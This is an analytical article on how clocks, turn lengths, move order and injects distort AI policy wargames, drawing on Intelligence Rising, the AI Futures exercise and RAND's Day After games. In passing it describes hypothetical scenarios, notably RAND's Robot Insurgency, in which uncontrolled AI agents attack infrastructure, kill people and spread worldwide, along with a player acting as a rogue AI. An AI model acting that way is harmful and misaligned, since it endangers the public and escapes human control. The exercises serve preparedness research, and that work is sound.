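# How time compression and turns distort AI policy wargames and agent simulations

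## What do clocks and turns do in an AI policy exercise?

An AI policy exercise is a game in which people play governments, AI companies and other powerful actors through a possible stretch of AI development. Universities, think tanks and forecasting groups run these games to train officials, find holes in plans and see how one actor's decisions change the options of the others. Most of the games compress months or years of imagined history into an afternoon, usually by playing in turns. In each turn, everyone decides, a facilitator works out the results, and the story jumps forward. Readers of the results need to know how the game's clock works before trying to tell which events reflect how competition over AI might really go and which come from the clock.

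### Wargames, tabletop exercises and simulations

In a wargame, people with conflicting aims compete, and their decisions shape what they face next. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) traces the form to Prussia in the late 18th century. It has since spread from troop movements to diplomacy, nuclear escalation and cyber operations. A tabletop exercise is looser. The EA Forum's *Tabletop exercises* defines it as an informal meeting in which members of an emergency team talk through their roles and responses, usually with a facilitator. Organisers do not distinguish strictly between the two terms, and some "tabletop exercises" about AI have rival teams and dice.

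A language-model simulation gives some or all of the roles to language models, AI systems that produce text. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes one example, a research project of the CIA and the technology investor In-Q-Tel in which people and conversational AI play together.

All of these formats have two clocks. Game time is the time that passes in the imagined world, and playing time is the real time that participants spend. The compression ratio is game time divided by playing time, with both in the same unit, so a game that covers 100 hours of events in one hour of play has a ratio of 100:1.

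The most obvious reason to compress time is that playing in real time would take too much of the participants' time. Playing a single month at its real speed would take twelve people about twenty working days each, or 240 person-days in total. A four-hour session with the same group takes six person-days. The people organisers most want are also the hardest to book. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise at RAND, a US policy research organisation, whose players included serving officials and former deputy secretaries. RAND's designers kept the exercise to two hours with no preparation so that they could repeat it with many different groups. There seems to be a limit to how short a game can be, though. Ross Gruetzemacher, a co-creator of the game Intelligence Rising, told Axios (*Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*) that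 his team had spent a lot of time trying to make a shorter version "and it just doesn't work".

The other reason is adjudication, the step in which a facilitator, a rule or a model determines what the players' actions cause. If one team imposes export controls while another steals a trained model and a third calls a summit, somebody has to work out the combined result, which is hard while the teams keep changing their minds. In the early free-form games that Avin and colleagues ran, the result depended heavily on the facilitator's own view of how the world works. A commenter on *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* who had played two different AI games wanted accurate responses to creative strategies, but felt that both games were limited by how much time the game master had to make quick rulings.

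Turns give the facilitator that time. A turn is a block of game time in which each player decides once, after which the facilitator announces the results. In a simultaneous turn, all players commit to their actions before they see what the others have chosen. The alternative to turns is running-time play, in which the game clock keeps moving while players decide.

Using language models as players removes the scheduling problem but not the adjudication problem. In a synchronous environment, the world changes only after every agent has finished, much as a facilitator waits for the slowest team, while in an asynchronous environment it keeps changing as agents work. Designers can also use a token clock, which advances simulated time by the number of tokens (pieces of text) a model generates.

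### One turn of Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a role-play game about the race to build advanced AI. Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge conceived it after taking part in a three-person AI role-play in 2017 that, according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, "did not end well". *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) later published in the journal *Futures*, is the main account of how the game plays. It draws on the reflections of facilitators who oversaw 43 games over four years.

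Intelligence Rising's *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, an undated set of slides for new players, lists four actors: the United States, China, Tencent and Alphabet. Each has a budget, a stock of "AI talent" (researchers), and scores for hard power (military force), soft power (influence) and cyber power.

In an imaginary turn covering 2029 and 2030, the facilitator describes the state of the world and the teams negotiate. Washington might offer Alphabet a contract in return for safety tests, and Beijing might ask both for a treaty. Each team then chooses two policy actions, at least one of them public, and assigns all its talent to basic research or to the products and capabilities that earlier research has unlocked. The teams commit simultaneously, so they learn of each other's public actions only afterwards.

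The facilitator then resolves everything at once with six-sided dice, on which a five or a six is a success. In the version that Avin and colleagues describe, a research project gets one die per unit of talent. If Alphabet has put three units on a new language technology, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%. If the project succeeds, the US team, which spent the same half hour planning a campaign to attract foreign researchers, hears of the breakthrough when the facilitator announces it. The team can't respond until the next turn, which covers 2031 and 2032.

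In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, a US presidential election takes place every two turns, so each turn represents two years. CSER gives the same figure. Avin and colleagues describe earlier games of four to eight turns, each representing one or two years. With two-year turns and two policy actions per turn, the US government gets four policy actions in a presidential term. Gruetzemacher told Axios that the race is very sensitive to changes of power in the United States, so when an election falls in the sequence of turns matters.

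A team wins by safely developing a "transformative" technology, which the slides define as either AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with the breadth of human ability) or CAIS (comprehensive AI services, a collection of specialised systems that together match that breadth). It also wins if one of its powers stays three points above the next highest for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or if anyone builds a transformative technology without enough safety work. Because a turn represents two years of game time, rivals have two years to reduce a leader's advantage but only one round of decisions.

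Sessions vary in content and length. CSER lists five versions of the game for different audiences, and in 2023 the designers added a "Policy Tree" that reflects newer research on governing frontier AI. The slides allow about 30 minutes a round and four to six rounds. CSER says a standard session takes around four hours, including introductions and summaries, and often covers ten to fourteen years of game time. At two years a round, that is five to seven rounds. Axios reports that a game takes four to five hours, or about three if abbreviated.

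### Two faster scripts

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, wrote *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research and reach superhuman ability by the end of 2027. Its exercise lets players continue that story. According to the group's *About Us* page, play starts in the scenario's April 2027, when a US company has built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. The exercise takes four hours and suits 8 to 14 people. The group says it has developed and run over 30 iterations, most of which ended with superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability.

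That page gives no turn length, but people who have hosted or played the game do. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an announcement by the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, describes a three-to-four-hour session with turns of about 30 minutes, each standing for one to three months. This version starts in January 2028. The roles include the US government, the leading company, China, the press and public, and the AIs themselves. A facilitator called "Reality" plays everyone else and rolls dice when an outcome is uncertain. Steven Adler, who played a rogue AI, also describes 30-minute rounds of a few months each in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*.

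Adler reports that in his session of the AI Futures exercise, AI abilities accelerated at the pace that *AI 2027* had forecast. Players could decide how to respond to fast AI progress, but its speed was an input to the exercise. A run that reaches superintelligence within a year or so therefore adds little evidence that real development would be that quick. In Intelligence Rising, the pace depends partly on play, because technology advances as teams allocate talent and roll dice.

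RAND's "Day After AGI" games simulate a meeting of the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. Ten to 16 participants all play on the same side, with no rival team, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The scenario is prewritten, set 12 to 18 months ahead, and has two turns. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page reports hundreds of simulations to date. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises with 119 participants about an AI-generated virus.

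The Robot Insurgency scenario, the subject of the report by Smith and colleagues, has two turns. In the first, a cyberattack through vehicles, drones and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and participants discuss what to recommend without knowing who is behind it. The second turn is set about one game week later. Participants get confirmation that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading worldwide. They advise the president again, and the facilitator then asks them to look back at their first response. Because the designers wrote the second turn in advance, nothing the group recommends in the first can stop the crisis from growing.

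| | Intelligence Rising | AI Futures exercise | RAND Day After (Robot Insurgency) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game time per turn | Two years | One to three months | About one week between turns |
| Playing time | About 30 minutes a round; usually four to five hours in all | About 30 minutes a round; three to four hours in all | Two hours in all |
| Number of turns | Four to seven | No fixed number published; six to eight would fill the session | Two |
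| Order of moves | Negotiation, simultaneous commitment, joint resolution | Roles act within the round; facilitator settles contested actions | One group deliberates together; no opposing player |
| End condition | A win, a shared loss or the last round | Usually superintelligence; otherwise the end of the session | End of the second turn, then a look back |

The turn count for the AI Futures exercise is an upper limit because briefing and debriefing also take time. *AGI Animals Wargame*, an adaptation for animal advocates, fitted four rounds into three hours. Sessions can also overrun. The commenter on the megagame post remembered an AI Futures game that lasted more than six hours.

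### How strong is the compression?

If a 30-minute round of the AI Futures exercise stands for one month, which averages about 730 hours, the ratio of simulated time to real time is roughly 1,500:1. If the round stands for three months, the ratio is about 4,400:1.

Intelligence Rising's time compression can be calculated per session or per round. The 43 games took almost 200 hours, or about 4.6 hours each. A typical session covers ten to fourteen years, which is about 87,700 to 122,700 hours, so its ratio of game time to real time is about 19,000:1 to 26,000:1. A single round covers two years in 30 minutes, a ratio of about 35,000:1. The session ratio is lower because introductions and summaries take up time without moving the game clock. Per round, Intelligence Rising compresses time 8 to 24 times as much as the AI Futures exercise.

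RAND's Robot Insurgency game covers one week in two hours, a ratio of 84:1. That ratio overstates the compression participants feel while they talk, because an hour of discussion stands for a meeting that might last about an hour, and then the story skips a week. Players miss the phone calls, staff papers and second thoughts that would have filled that week.

In a turn-based game, the clock stops during discussion and jumps forward when the turn is resolved, so the compression ratio is only an average. Two games with the same ratio can give players very different amounts of control, and counting decisions per unit of game time shows this difference better. A team in Intelligence Rising takes two policy actions every two game years, an average of one a year, while a player in the AI Futures exercise gets four to twelve rounds of decisions per game year.

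How much a turn leaves out also depends on how fast the imagined world changes. If a measure of AI capability doubled every six months (a six-month doubling time), it would grow sixteenfold within a two-year turn and by about 12% within a one-month turn.

### Five choices that organisers make

People who complain that an exercise "went too fast" may mean any of five settings. Two are the compression ratio and the length of each turn in game time. The third is the order of moves, or whether players commit simultaneously or one after another. The fourth is when information arrives, which organisers control partly through injects, the new facts or events they introduce during play. The fifth is the horizon, meaning how long the game will last and what the players know about that. These settings often change together, but they don't have to.

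An invented game shows how each can vary independently. Two AI labs and a government play one year, from January to December, in four turns of three months. Each turn takes 30 minutes, so the ratio of simulated time to real time is about 4,400:1. All three players commit to their actions at the same time, and the actions take effect when the turn ends. In mid-May, thieves steal one lab's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. The organisers announce the theft at the end of June. Everyone knows that play stops in December.

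The government can first respond in the July-to-September turn, and its response takes effect at the end of September, four and a half months after the theft. That interval is the reaction lag, the game time between an event and when another player's response takes effect.

If each turn lasts an hour instead of 30 minutes, the ratio halves to about 2,200:1. The government has twice as long to think and may well choose better, but the lag is still four and a half months because the timing of events in the imagined year hasn't changed.

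If the original game instead used one-month turns of ten minutes each, it would have three times as many turns, each a third as long, and the ratio of simulated time to real time would stay the same. The organisers would still announce the theft at the end of June, but the government's response would take effect at the end of July, cutting the lag between the theft and the response to two and a half months.

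If the turns last three months again and only the order of moves changes, the lag returns to four and a half months. The labs now commit first, and the government sees their decisions before it chooses, all within the same 30 minutes. The government can then fit its response to what the labs have done instead of guessing.

The organisers can change the timing of information alone by announcing the news as an inject halfway through the April-to-June discussion, before anyone has committed to a move. The government can then act in that same turn, which shortens the lag to six weeks. Players still have the same amount of time and the same number of turns as in the original game.

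Organisers can change the horizon without changing any lag or ratio. For example, if they still stop the game in December but don't tell players the date, no player can save a move for a turn they know will be the last.

The Robot Insurgency runs show how much one of these settings can affect an exercise. Smith and colleagues found that participants' preferred response depended on who they thought had launched the attack. They saw an attack by China as an act of war that called for an assertive response, but if the attacker was a rogue AI, they wanted to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks. The designers withheld the attacker's identity for one turn and one game week. If an inject had revealed it ten minutes into the first turn, the same people would have had a different debate at nearly the same compression ratio.

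Existing exercises differ on several of these settings at once, which limits what anyone can learn by comparing them. In Intelligence Rising, according to Axios' summary of its developers' account, governments that see themselves falling behind sometimes turn to military action to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI. The cause might be the rivalry the game is meant to portray, but it might also be a two-year wait before the next decision, a commitment made without seeing the other teams' moves, or the knowledge that few rounds remain. If the AI Futures exercise produced fewer such attacks, we still wouldn't know which of these was responsible, because its turns are shorter, its roles are different and its technology follows a script. Finding out would require games that change one setting and keep the others fixed.

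## What happens to deliberation when months are squeezed into hours?

Compressing time introduces two opposite errors, and both can occur in the same exercise. Players lose the staff work, consultation, second thoughts and learning that fill the months before a real decision, which makes governments look less competent than they are. Players also skip the delays that follow a real decision, because a law or treaty they agree on in ten minutes can take effect at once. This makes governments look more powerful than they are.

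### A licensing rule in a government and in a game

Suppose the US government wants to require developers to get a license before starting a frontier training run, the huge computation that produces one of the most capable AI models. On a fast timetable, Congress might take nine months to pass a law, and an agency might take six months to draft detailed rules. The public would then have two months to comment, the agency would take six months to revise the draft, and developers would get two months' notice before the rules took effect. That adds up to 25 months, not counting lawsuits.

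People spend much of that time thinking. The agency's engineers have to decide how to measure the size of a training run. Companies might point out that a rule written for one large data centre would miss a run spread across several. Diplomats ask whether allies would adopt the same rule. Over two years, officials also see new models come out and learn whether their original threshold still covers the right ones.

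In Intelligence Rising, the US team might spend ten minutes on the same policy, because it also has to negotiate, take a second policy action and allocate researchers within the half-hour round. The players write something like "license all large training runs" and the facilitator decides what happens. There is no draft for anyone to comment on. If the threshold is badly chosen, the team finds out two game years later or not at all.

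The policy takes effect at about the right time, though, because a two-year turn is close to the 25 months of the real process. The AI Futures exercise has the opposite problem because its turns last one to three months. If the facilitator puts the licensing rule into force at the end of the turn, it arrives 22 to 24 months early. A measure of AI capability that doubles every six months would grow roughly 13- to 16-fold in that time.

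Shorter turns give players more chances to reconsider and shorten the reaction lag, but they make instant laws less realistic. A facilitator can correct for this by ruling that a law takes effect several turns later, or that Congress rejects it. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising do something similar for nationalisation. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* describes extra checks when the US team tries to take over an AI company, such as a roll that stands for opposition in Congress or a contest of soft power that stands for the company's legal challenge. These checks change the odds that the policy succeeds, but they don't by themselves make a successful policy take longer. The facilitators also acknowledge that they resolved nationalisations differently from one another, so the same policy could face different obstacles in different games.

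A game can also match its turns to a real institutional cycle. Payload's *The Pentagon and Silicon Valley Game Out the Tech Arms Race* describes an eight-player game about AI investment with four rounds, each tied to the yearly passage of the National Defense Authorization Act, the law in which Congress sets US defence policy. Five government participants played the heads of AI companies, and three people from the private sector played the Defense Department, Congress and the White House. Yearly rounds suit policies that have to go through a yearly bill, but work less well for an emergency order, which a president could issue within days.

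RAND's Day After exercises supply some of the missing staff work. In the Robot Insurgency runs that Smith and colleagues report, an expert briefed the participants and answered questions, and the participants' fictional staffs presented courses of action. This let people with no preparation discuss a complicated crisis within minutes, but the designers chose many of the options they considered. Between runs, the designers made small changes to the scenario and those options to sharpen the discussion, so later groups benefited from what the designers had learned from earlier ones.

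It is harder to give participants a chance to reconsider. The Robot Insurgency exercise ends with a look back, and some runs add backcasting, in which participants work backwards from the crisis to what could have prevented it. But by then they know who launched the attack, so they are judging their earlier advice with hindsight rather than changing their minds while still uncertain.

Real leaders sometimes change their minds within days. President Kennedy leaned towards an air strike when he learned of Soviet missiles in Cuba on 16 October 1962, but he announced a naval blockade six days later. The Robot Insurgency scenario skips a week, which is about as long as Kennedy took to reconsider.

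### Two actions per turn

Intelligence Rising limits teams to two policy actions per turn, which its designers say creates an "attention economy". A team that uses its two actions to license training runs and negotiate a treaty can't address unemployment or cyber defence until the next turn.

This cap is different from time pressure, although both can leave players feeling that they couldn't do enough. If the US team had a whole day for its turn instead of half an hour, it would probably choose better actions, but it could still take only two. Without the cap, the team could issue as many hasty orders as it could write down in half an hour.

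There is a good case for some kind of cap, because a president has limited political capital and can't personally push twenty major policies at once. But governments also do many things in parallel. While a president negotiates a treaty, agencies keep regulating medicines, banks and car safety without needing much of the president's time. Two actions in two years might be a fair limit on major presidential initiatives, but it's very low for everything a government does.

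The cap also affects technology and policy differently, because allocating researchers to AI development uses no policy actions, while dealing with the consequences often does. In the online version of Intelligence Rising, for example, players can use their actions to try to reduce a list of "concerns", the harmful effects of AI applications.

A backlog can build up when players have too few actions each turn. Suppose new products create three concerns per turn, and each takes one government action to fix. The United States and China have four actions per turn between them. If each uses one on their rivalry, two are left for the three concerns, so the backlog grows by one every turn. An extra hour of discussion wouldn't help unless the players found a single action that dealt with two concerns.

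The facilitators report that US teams sometimes used their actions only to improve their party's chances at the next election, especially in the turn before the vote. A team that uses both actions this way puts off AI policy for two game years. In some games, governments took strong action on AI safety early and then moved on to other goals. Real governments lose interest in problems too, but it's hard to tell how much of this shift came from complacency and how much from having only two actions.

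### Does time pressure change what people choose?

Having less time to think might also change players' preferences. One well-known claim from psychology is that hurried people cooperate more. If this were true of policy exercises, short turns might produce too many agreements.

The claim comes from Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012). The first author is the psychologist David Rand, who has no connection to the RAND organisation's exercises. Participants played an anonymous game in groups of four. Each person received some money and chose how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenters enlarged and shared equally among the group. If the experimenters double the pot, each contributed dollar pays 50 cents to every player, so the group gains a dollar but the contributor loses 50 cents.

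Some participants had to decide within ten seconds, and others had to wait before deciding. Those who had to decide quickly contributed more. *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?* describes the researchers' explanation that cooperation usually benefits people in daily life, so they develop a cooperative first impulse and become selfish only when they reflect. Psychologists call this the social heuristics hypothesis.

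Twenty-one research teams then repeated a version of the experiment, using an analysis they had planned in advance. Their *Registered replication report* (2017) first included everyone assigned to each condition, whether or not they kept to the time limit. Contributions under time pressure were 0.37 percentage points lower, practically no difference. When the teams counted only people who had kept to the limits, as the original researchers had done, the hurried group contributed 10.37 points more, compared with 15.31 points more in the original experiment.

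The two analyses give different results because about two-thirds of the people in the hurried condition missed the deadline. Excluding them can create a difference even if time pressure affects nobody's choice. For example, each condition might have 100 people, of whom half always give 80% of their money and half always give 40%, for an average of 60%. If 40 of the 50 generous people in the hurried condition beat the ten-second limit but only 20 of the other 50 do, the average among those who made it is about 67%. If nearly everyone in the delayed condition follows the rules, their average stays at 60%, and time pressure seems to have raised giving by seven points. The replication teams concluded that their results fit this kind of selection bias, with no causal effect of time pressure.

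Later evidence hasn't settled the matter. *Is intuition really cooperative?* (2018) describes a meta-analysis by Rand that included 27 studies of time limits or delays in social dilemmas, where individual and group interests conflict. Researchers outside the original group ran 12 of those studies, and none found that time pressure increased cooperation. The 2018 experimenters designed their own test to improve compliance and found an increase, which they believed was the first independent evidence of the effect from a time-pressure experiment.

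Other experiments suggest that the results depend heavily on the details of the design. Participants can usually read the instructions for as long as they like, so they can decide what to do before the ten seconds start. *Rethinking spontaneous giving* prevented this by putting the time limit on the instruction screen itself. Its participants played a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Extreme time pressure made them cooperate less.

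How experimenters describe the game also seems to matter. In *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas*, Cone and Rand (2014) found that time pressure increased contributions when they presented the game as a competition, but not when they used the standard cooperative description. They also cite earlier work in which experience with laboratory games weakened the effect.

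These results don't justify predicting that short turns will make officials more or less cooperative. A half-hour turn is 180 times as long as a ten-second limit. Officials in an exercise also talk to their teammates, represent an institution's interests rather than their own, and expect to meet the same rivals again next turn. If experience with artificial games weakens the effect, it could be weaker still among people who regularly take part in policy exercises.

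The selection problem may carry over better than the finding about cooperation. The record of a fast exercise mostly contains proposals that somebody finished in time, which favors people who arrive with a plan over people who need to work one out. A retaliatory cyberattack takes one sentence to propose, while a treaty with inspections might need an hour of technical discussion. Short turns could therefore produce more attacks and fewer treaties without changing what anyone wants. The laboratory experiments didn't test this conjecture, but it's a more plausible explanation of how time pressure could lead to bad policy than a sudden change in the players' generosity.

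### Are governments too slow, or did the designers make them slow?

AI policy exercises often seem to show that governments can't keep up with AI. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising report that companies' progress outpaced governments' planning in most games. Government teams mainly reacted to problems that had already appeared. Some were still working on misinformation and data governance while companies were automating jobs on a large scale or pursuing the game's most advanced AI. The game's global stability score, which starts at seven out of ten, typically fell to two or three by the fourth turn. The facilitators attribute this mainly to unaddressed concerns about AI and to hostile actions between the United States and China.

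The designers built part of this result into the game. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* explains that companies race ahead and create problems for states unless governments regulate or invest in foresight. The designers based this choice on history. Car regulation took roughly a century to bring deaths close to their lowest level, and social media went unregulated for more than a decade. These precedents support the assumption that regulators will lag, but a game that starts from that assumption can't provide much more evidence for it.

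The designers also made AI progress faster than their own median estimates. They wanted participants to consider that progress might surprise them, and a shorter timeline let them keep the geopolitical situation familiar. They later found that the faster pace matched real developments better than their estimates had. This makes the pace easier to defend as an input, but it doesn't show whether a real government would respond as slowly as a team with half an hour and two actions.

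Although the designers controlled the pace, some of the finding comes from how the players behaved. The rules allowed governments to act early, but most didn't do enough. The facilitators also say that government players struggled to think of inventive regulations and rarely seemed aware that early choices would limit later ones.

Still, those players had no civil service to help them. The designers left games with the research-based Policy Tree out of their analysis, so it doesn't show whether government teams became less reactive with it. If they did, a lack of prepared options would explain part of the original pattern.

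The evidence is also fairly informal. It comes from three facilitators who helped create the game and who filled in documentation forms for only 17 of the 43 games. They acknowledge that their impressions aren't independent, because they regularly shared lessons with each other.

RAND's exercises could be circular in the same way, presenting an assumption as a finding. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven two-hour games held between June 2025 and April 2026. Former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers played the president's senior national security advisers. In the scenario, China runs an online influence campaign that exploits Americans' anger about AI safety and job losses, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure.

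The players struggled to work out who was responsible and choose a response quickly enough. RAND warns that such a campaign could lead to violence before the United States can respond. But the designers decided when the campaign would escalate and gave the players two hours. The games didn't measure how many days the intelligence agencies would need to identify the attacker, so they can't show that the agencies would be too slow to prevent violence.

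They provide better evidence about why the decision was difficult. Protest, foreign influence, cyber intrusion and physical attack were hard to tell apart, and the players saw gaps in coordination between federal and state officials. Another two hours wouldn't have removed either problem.

A wider set of RAND games starts from a similar premise. RAND describes 26 games across five scenarios, played between June 2025 and February 2026, and says that in each scenario advances in AGI "outpace governance". Because the scenarios assume this, the 26 games are not 26 separate pieces of evidence that governance will fall behind.

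Some organisers warn their readers about this kind of problem. The American Foreign Policy Council ran an exercise about crises on the Moon, including a Chinese land grab and a rescue in space. The council's *Workshop 2 After Action Report* (2024) notes that the recommendations came from a "high-pressure, time-constrained simulation" meant to emphasise how difficult it is to respond in real time. A reader who knows this won't mistake the participants' difficulty for a surprising finding.

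Designers can reply that real officials face these limits too. Cabinet members meet for an hour or two, know less than they'd like and may have no plan for the crisis. Smith and colleagues expect US policy on AGI to develop largely through crises and specific incidents, because AGI's effects are too uncertain for the government to address mainly in advance. If they're right, it makes sense to practise deciding under pressure and to find out beforehand what officials will wish they had.

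The Robot Insurgency runs offer some support for this reply. Participants asked for rapid analysis of AI systems, a list of vulnerable infrastructure and estimates of the economic damage that emergency measures would cause. A real staff could produce some of this during the week that the exercise skips, so the requests partly reflect the missing staff. But in all four runs, participants also wanted to shut down specific compromised machines and doubted that the government could. This concern came up both in a group of 11 current or former government officials and in a group of 11 analysts and one official, which makes it harder to blame on inexperienced players. Working with the makers of robots and vehicles to add a way to switch them off would also take much longer than a week.

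Rich Girven of RAND says the purpose of the series is preparedness rather than prediction. He reports 52 runs of nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours. The designers assumed a crisis, but that doesn't matter much for preparedness. A fire drill also assumes a fire and can still reveal a locked exit, though it can't show how often buildings burn down or whether the fire brigade usually arrives too late.

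Girven also says that the exercises provide signals about how the quality of decisions changes as technology speeds up. But the exercises can't isolate the effect of speed, because all the sessions last two hours and the scenarios differ in much more than the speed of AI. To test the claim, the designers would have to give similar groups the same crisis with faster or slower AI progress.

### When players think time is running out

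The time players believe is left in the imagined world can matter separately from the time they have in the room, as RAND's Two Moonshots scenario shows. In its first turn, US intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to build AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading US company says it has crossed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for direct support.

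*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs. Participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had to respond, which depended on what they understood AGI to be. Those who thought the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the US lead to reach an understanding with China.

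The participants faced the same crisis and had the same session length but still disagreed, so the short session can't fully explain the difference. Their beliefs about AGI clearly mattered. It's less clear how much the perceived deadline mattered on its own, because people who expected a decisive first-mover advantage had another reason to act aggressively. The scenario included a 12-month target, but participants still had to judge whether to believe it.

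Many participants also recommended investing capital and relaxing energy regulations to help US companies. Both measures might take longer than the 12 months in the Chinese plan to produce more computing power. A group can recommend them in a two-hour discussion without having to show that the new power stations or data centres would be ready in time.

According to Predd and colleagues, the government would also have to short-circuit its traditional processes to carry out the more aggressive responses. In a real crisis, this could mean acting without the agencies that might spot a mistake or the allies whose help the plan needs. Participants in the exercise could recommend this without experiencing the consequences, because the two-hour format had already left out most of those processes.

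## How do turns change the way players meet a surprise?

To respond to a surprise, a government has to notice it, tell the right people and put a decision into effect. Each step takes time. In a turn-based game, the schedule of turns sets most of these delays and can make them much longer or shorter than in reality.

### The average wait is one and a half turns

Suppose each turn covers a length of game time T. Thieves steal an AI model during a turn, the facilitator announces the theft when the turn ends, and the players' response takes effect at the end of the next turn. If the theft happens at time t in the turn, the players wait T − t to hear about it and another T for their response to take effect, so the reaction lag is 2T − t. The theft is equally likely to happen at any moment in the turn, so t averages T/2 and the lag averages 1.5T.

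With three-month turns, the average lag before a response takes effect is 4.5 months, but it ranges from three to six. The response takes effect six months after a theft on 1 April but only three months after one on 30 June, even though the government is no more alert in the second case.

By the same formula, the average lag is six weeks to 4.5 months in the AI Futures exercise and three years in Intelligence Rising. If the Intelligence Rising facilitator treats a breakthrough as happening when the dice land, at the end of the turn, the lag falls to two years. Some games use far shorter turns. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a wargame about NATO's defence of the Arctic whose five turns covered roughly 24 hours. Each turn stood for just under five hours, so the average lag by this formula would be about seven hours.

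Players learn of an event without delay if organisers introduce it as an inject at the start of a turn. The lag is then one full turn if the response takes effect at the end of that turn, or almost nothing if the facilitator applies it immediately. Depending on these choices, a game with three-month turns can give the same government anything from almost no delay to a six-month delay.

The effect of the lag depends on W, the time players have before it's too late to respond, and T, the length of a turn. If W is less than T, every response to an event announced at the turn's end comes too late, however good it is. If W is at least 2T, every response comes in time. Between those limits, the chance of responding in time is (W − T)/T.

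For example, a government might have four months to act before thieves can use a stolen model. With three-month turns, its response would arrive in time only if the theft fell in the last month of a turn, a one-in-three chance. With one-month turns, it would always arrive in time. Observers of the two games could reach opposite conclusions about whether governments can cope with theft. The same lag also determines how long a player can profit from breaking an agreement before anyone can retaliate.

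### What an inject leaves out

Players usually receive an inject as an established fact. The facilitator says that hackers have stolen a model, and the players start discussing what to do.

The first sign of a real theft might be an unusual amount of data leaving a server at night. An engineer has to notice it and work out whether it's a backup, a fault or an attack. If it's an attack, her company has to find out who is behind it. A manager has to decide whether to call the government, and an official has to decide whether the problem is serious enough to interrupt a cabinet secretary. Any of these steps could take days, and the engineer might assume it was a backup and do nothing.

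An inject can spare players all the work of noticing an event, doubting it, attributing it to someone and deciding whether to call a meeting. They can't miss the event, and they have little reason to dismiss it as a false alarm because they know the organisers wouldn't have interrupted the game for nothing.

RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise preserves some of the uncertainty by withholding the attacker's identity in the first turn, but its players are already in a meeting when they hear about the attack. They also receive an intelligence assessment describing similar attacks around the world, so nobody has to work out that a crashed vehicle in Los Angeles and a failed water system elsewhere belong to the same attack. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, used the same method with senior officials in Germany,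 the Netherlands and France. Each session cast 15 to 20 officials as Cabinet members, so they didn't have to decide whether to convene the Cabinet either.

Organisers can make an event more ambiguous without making the game longer. The National Security Institute deliberately gave its players incomplete information. In one move, NATO's players had to decide whether a platform was civilian infrastructure, a commercial activity or a military encroachment, but they still knew that it deserved their attention.

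A game meant to rehearse the decision meeting can reasonably skip the steps before it. Otherwise, former deputy secretaries who have come for two hours would spend most of that time waiting for someone to read a server log. But if the group chooses a good response within an hour, that shows only that it can choose well once it has been told what happened, not that a government would respond within an hour.

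The Robot Insurgency participants recognised part of this problem. Smith and colleagues report that they expected the government to have limited ability to monitor the AI's behaviour and to need information from the owners and operators of affected networks. Company employees would therefore be the most likely to notice the attack first, but they have no role in this exercise.

### Hermann's simulated crises

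Researchers used games to study surprise long before anyone used them for AI policy. In *International Crisis as a Situational Variable*, the political scientist Charles Hermann (1969) defined a crisis as a situation that threatens a government's high-priority goals, leaves little time to respond before it changes, and surprises decision-makers. He expected governments to decide differently when all three traits were present than when only one or two were.

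Hermann tested his ideas with the Inter-Nation Simulation, a game in which people run imaginary countries. 野林 (Nobayashi) describes the design in *国際危機研究の枠組*, a Japanese review of Hermann's book on the experiment. In autumn 1963, 325 US Navy petty officers played 11 runs of the game, each divided into seven periods. Hermann introduced the crises in the last period. He then used the players' written messages, questionnaires and recordings of their meetings to compare how they made decisions in crises and in other situations.

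He had 26 hypotheses about the difference. The results confirmed 13 and did not confirm ten, and the data sources conflicted on the other three.

In a crisis, players were more likely to take hostile action against the country that had started it and less likely to cooperate with that country. They also made more exploratory moves towards it. Fewer people took part in the decision, and they agreed more often about which national goals were at stake. They communicated more within their own government and looked harder for support for their decision, but they were less confident that it would protect those goals.

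Hermann's experiment gave less support to some familiar ideas about crises. It didn't confirm that players searched for less information to work out what was happening, and the evidence conflicted on whether they considered fewer options. The experiment therefore only weakly supports the idea that a surprised government seizes on the first plan it thinks of.

Players were also more likely to act in a crisis than in other situations if they thought the other side was hostile or had acted deliberately, and less likely if they thought it was friendly. But Hermann didn't confirm that they held back when they thought the event was an accident. If the same is true of AI incidents, evidence that a rival's system had malfunctioned might calm a government less than the rival hopes.

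The results also suggest that crisis behaviour doesn't require surprise. According to Nobayashi, a high threat combined with either short time or surprise produced a very different decision process from that in the other situations. An organiser could therefore warn players about a crisis in advance and still see crisis behaviour if the threat was high and time was short.

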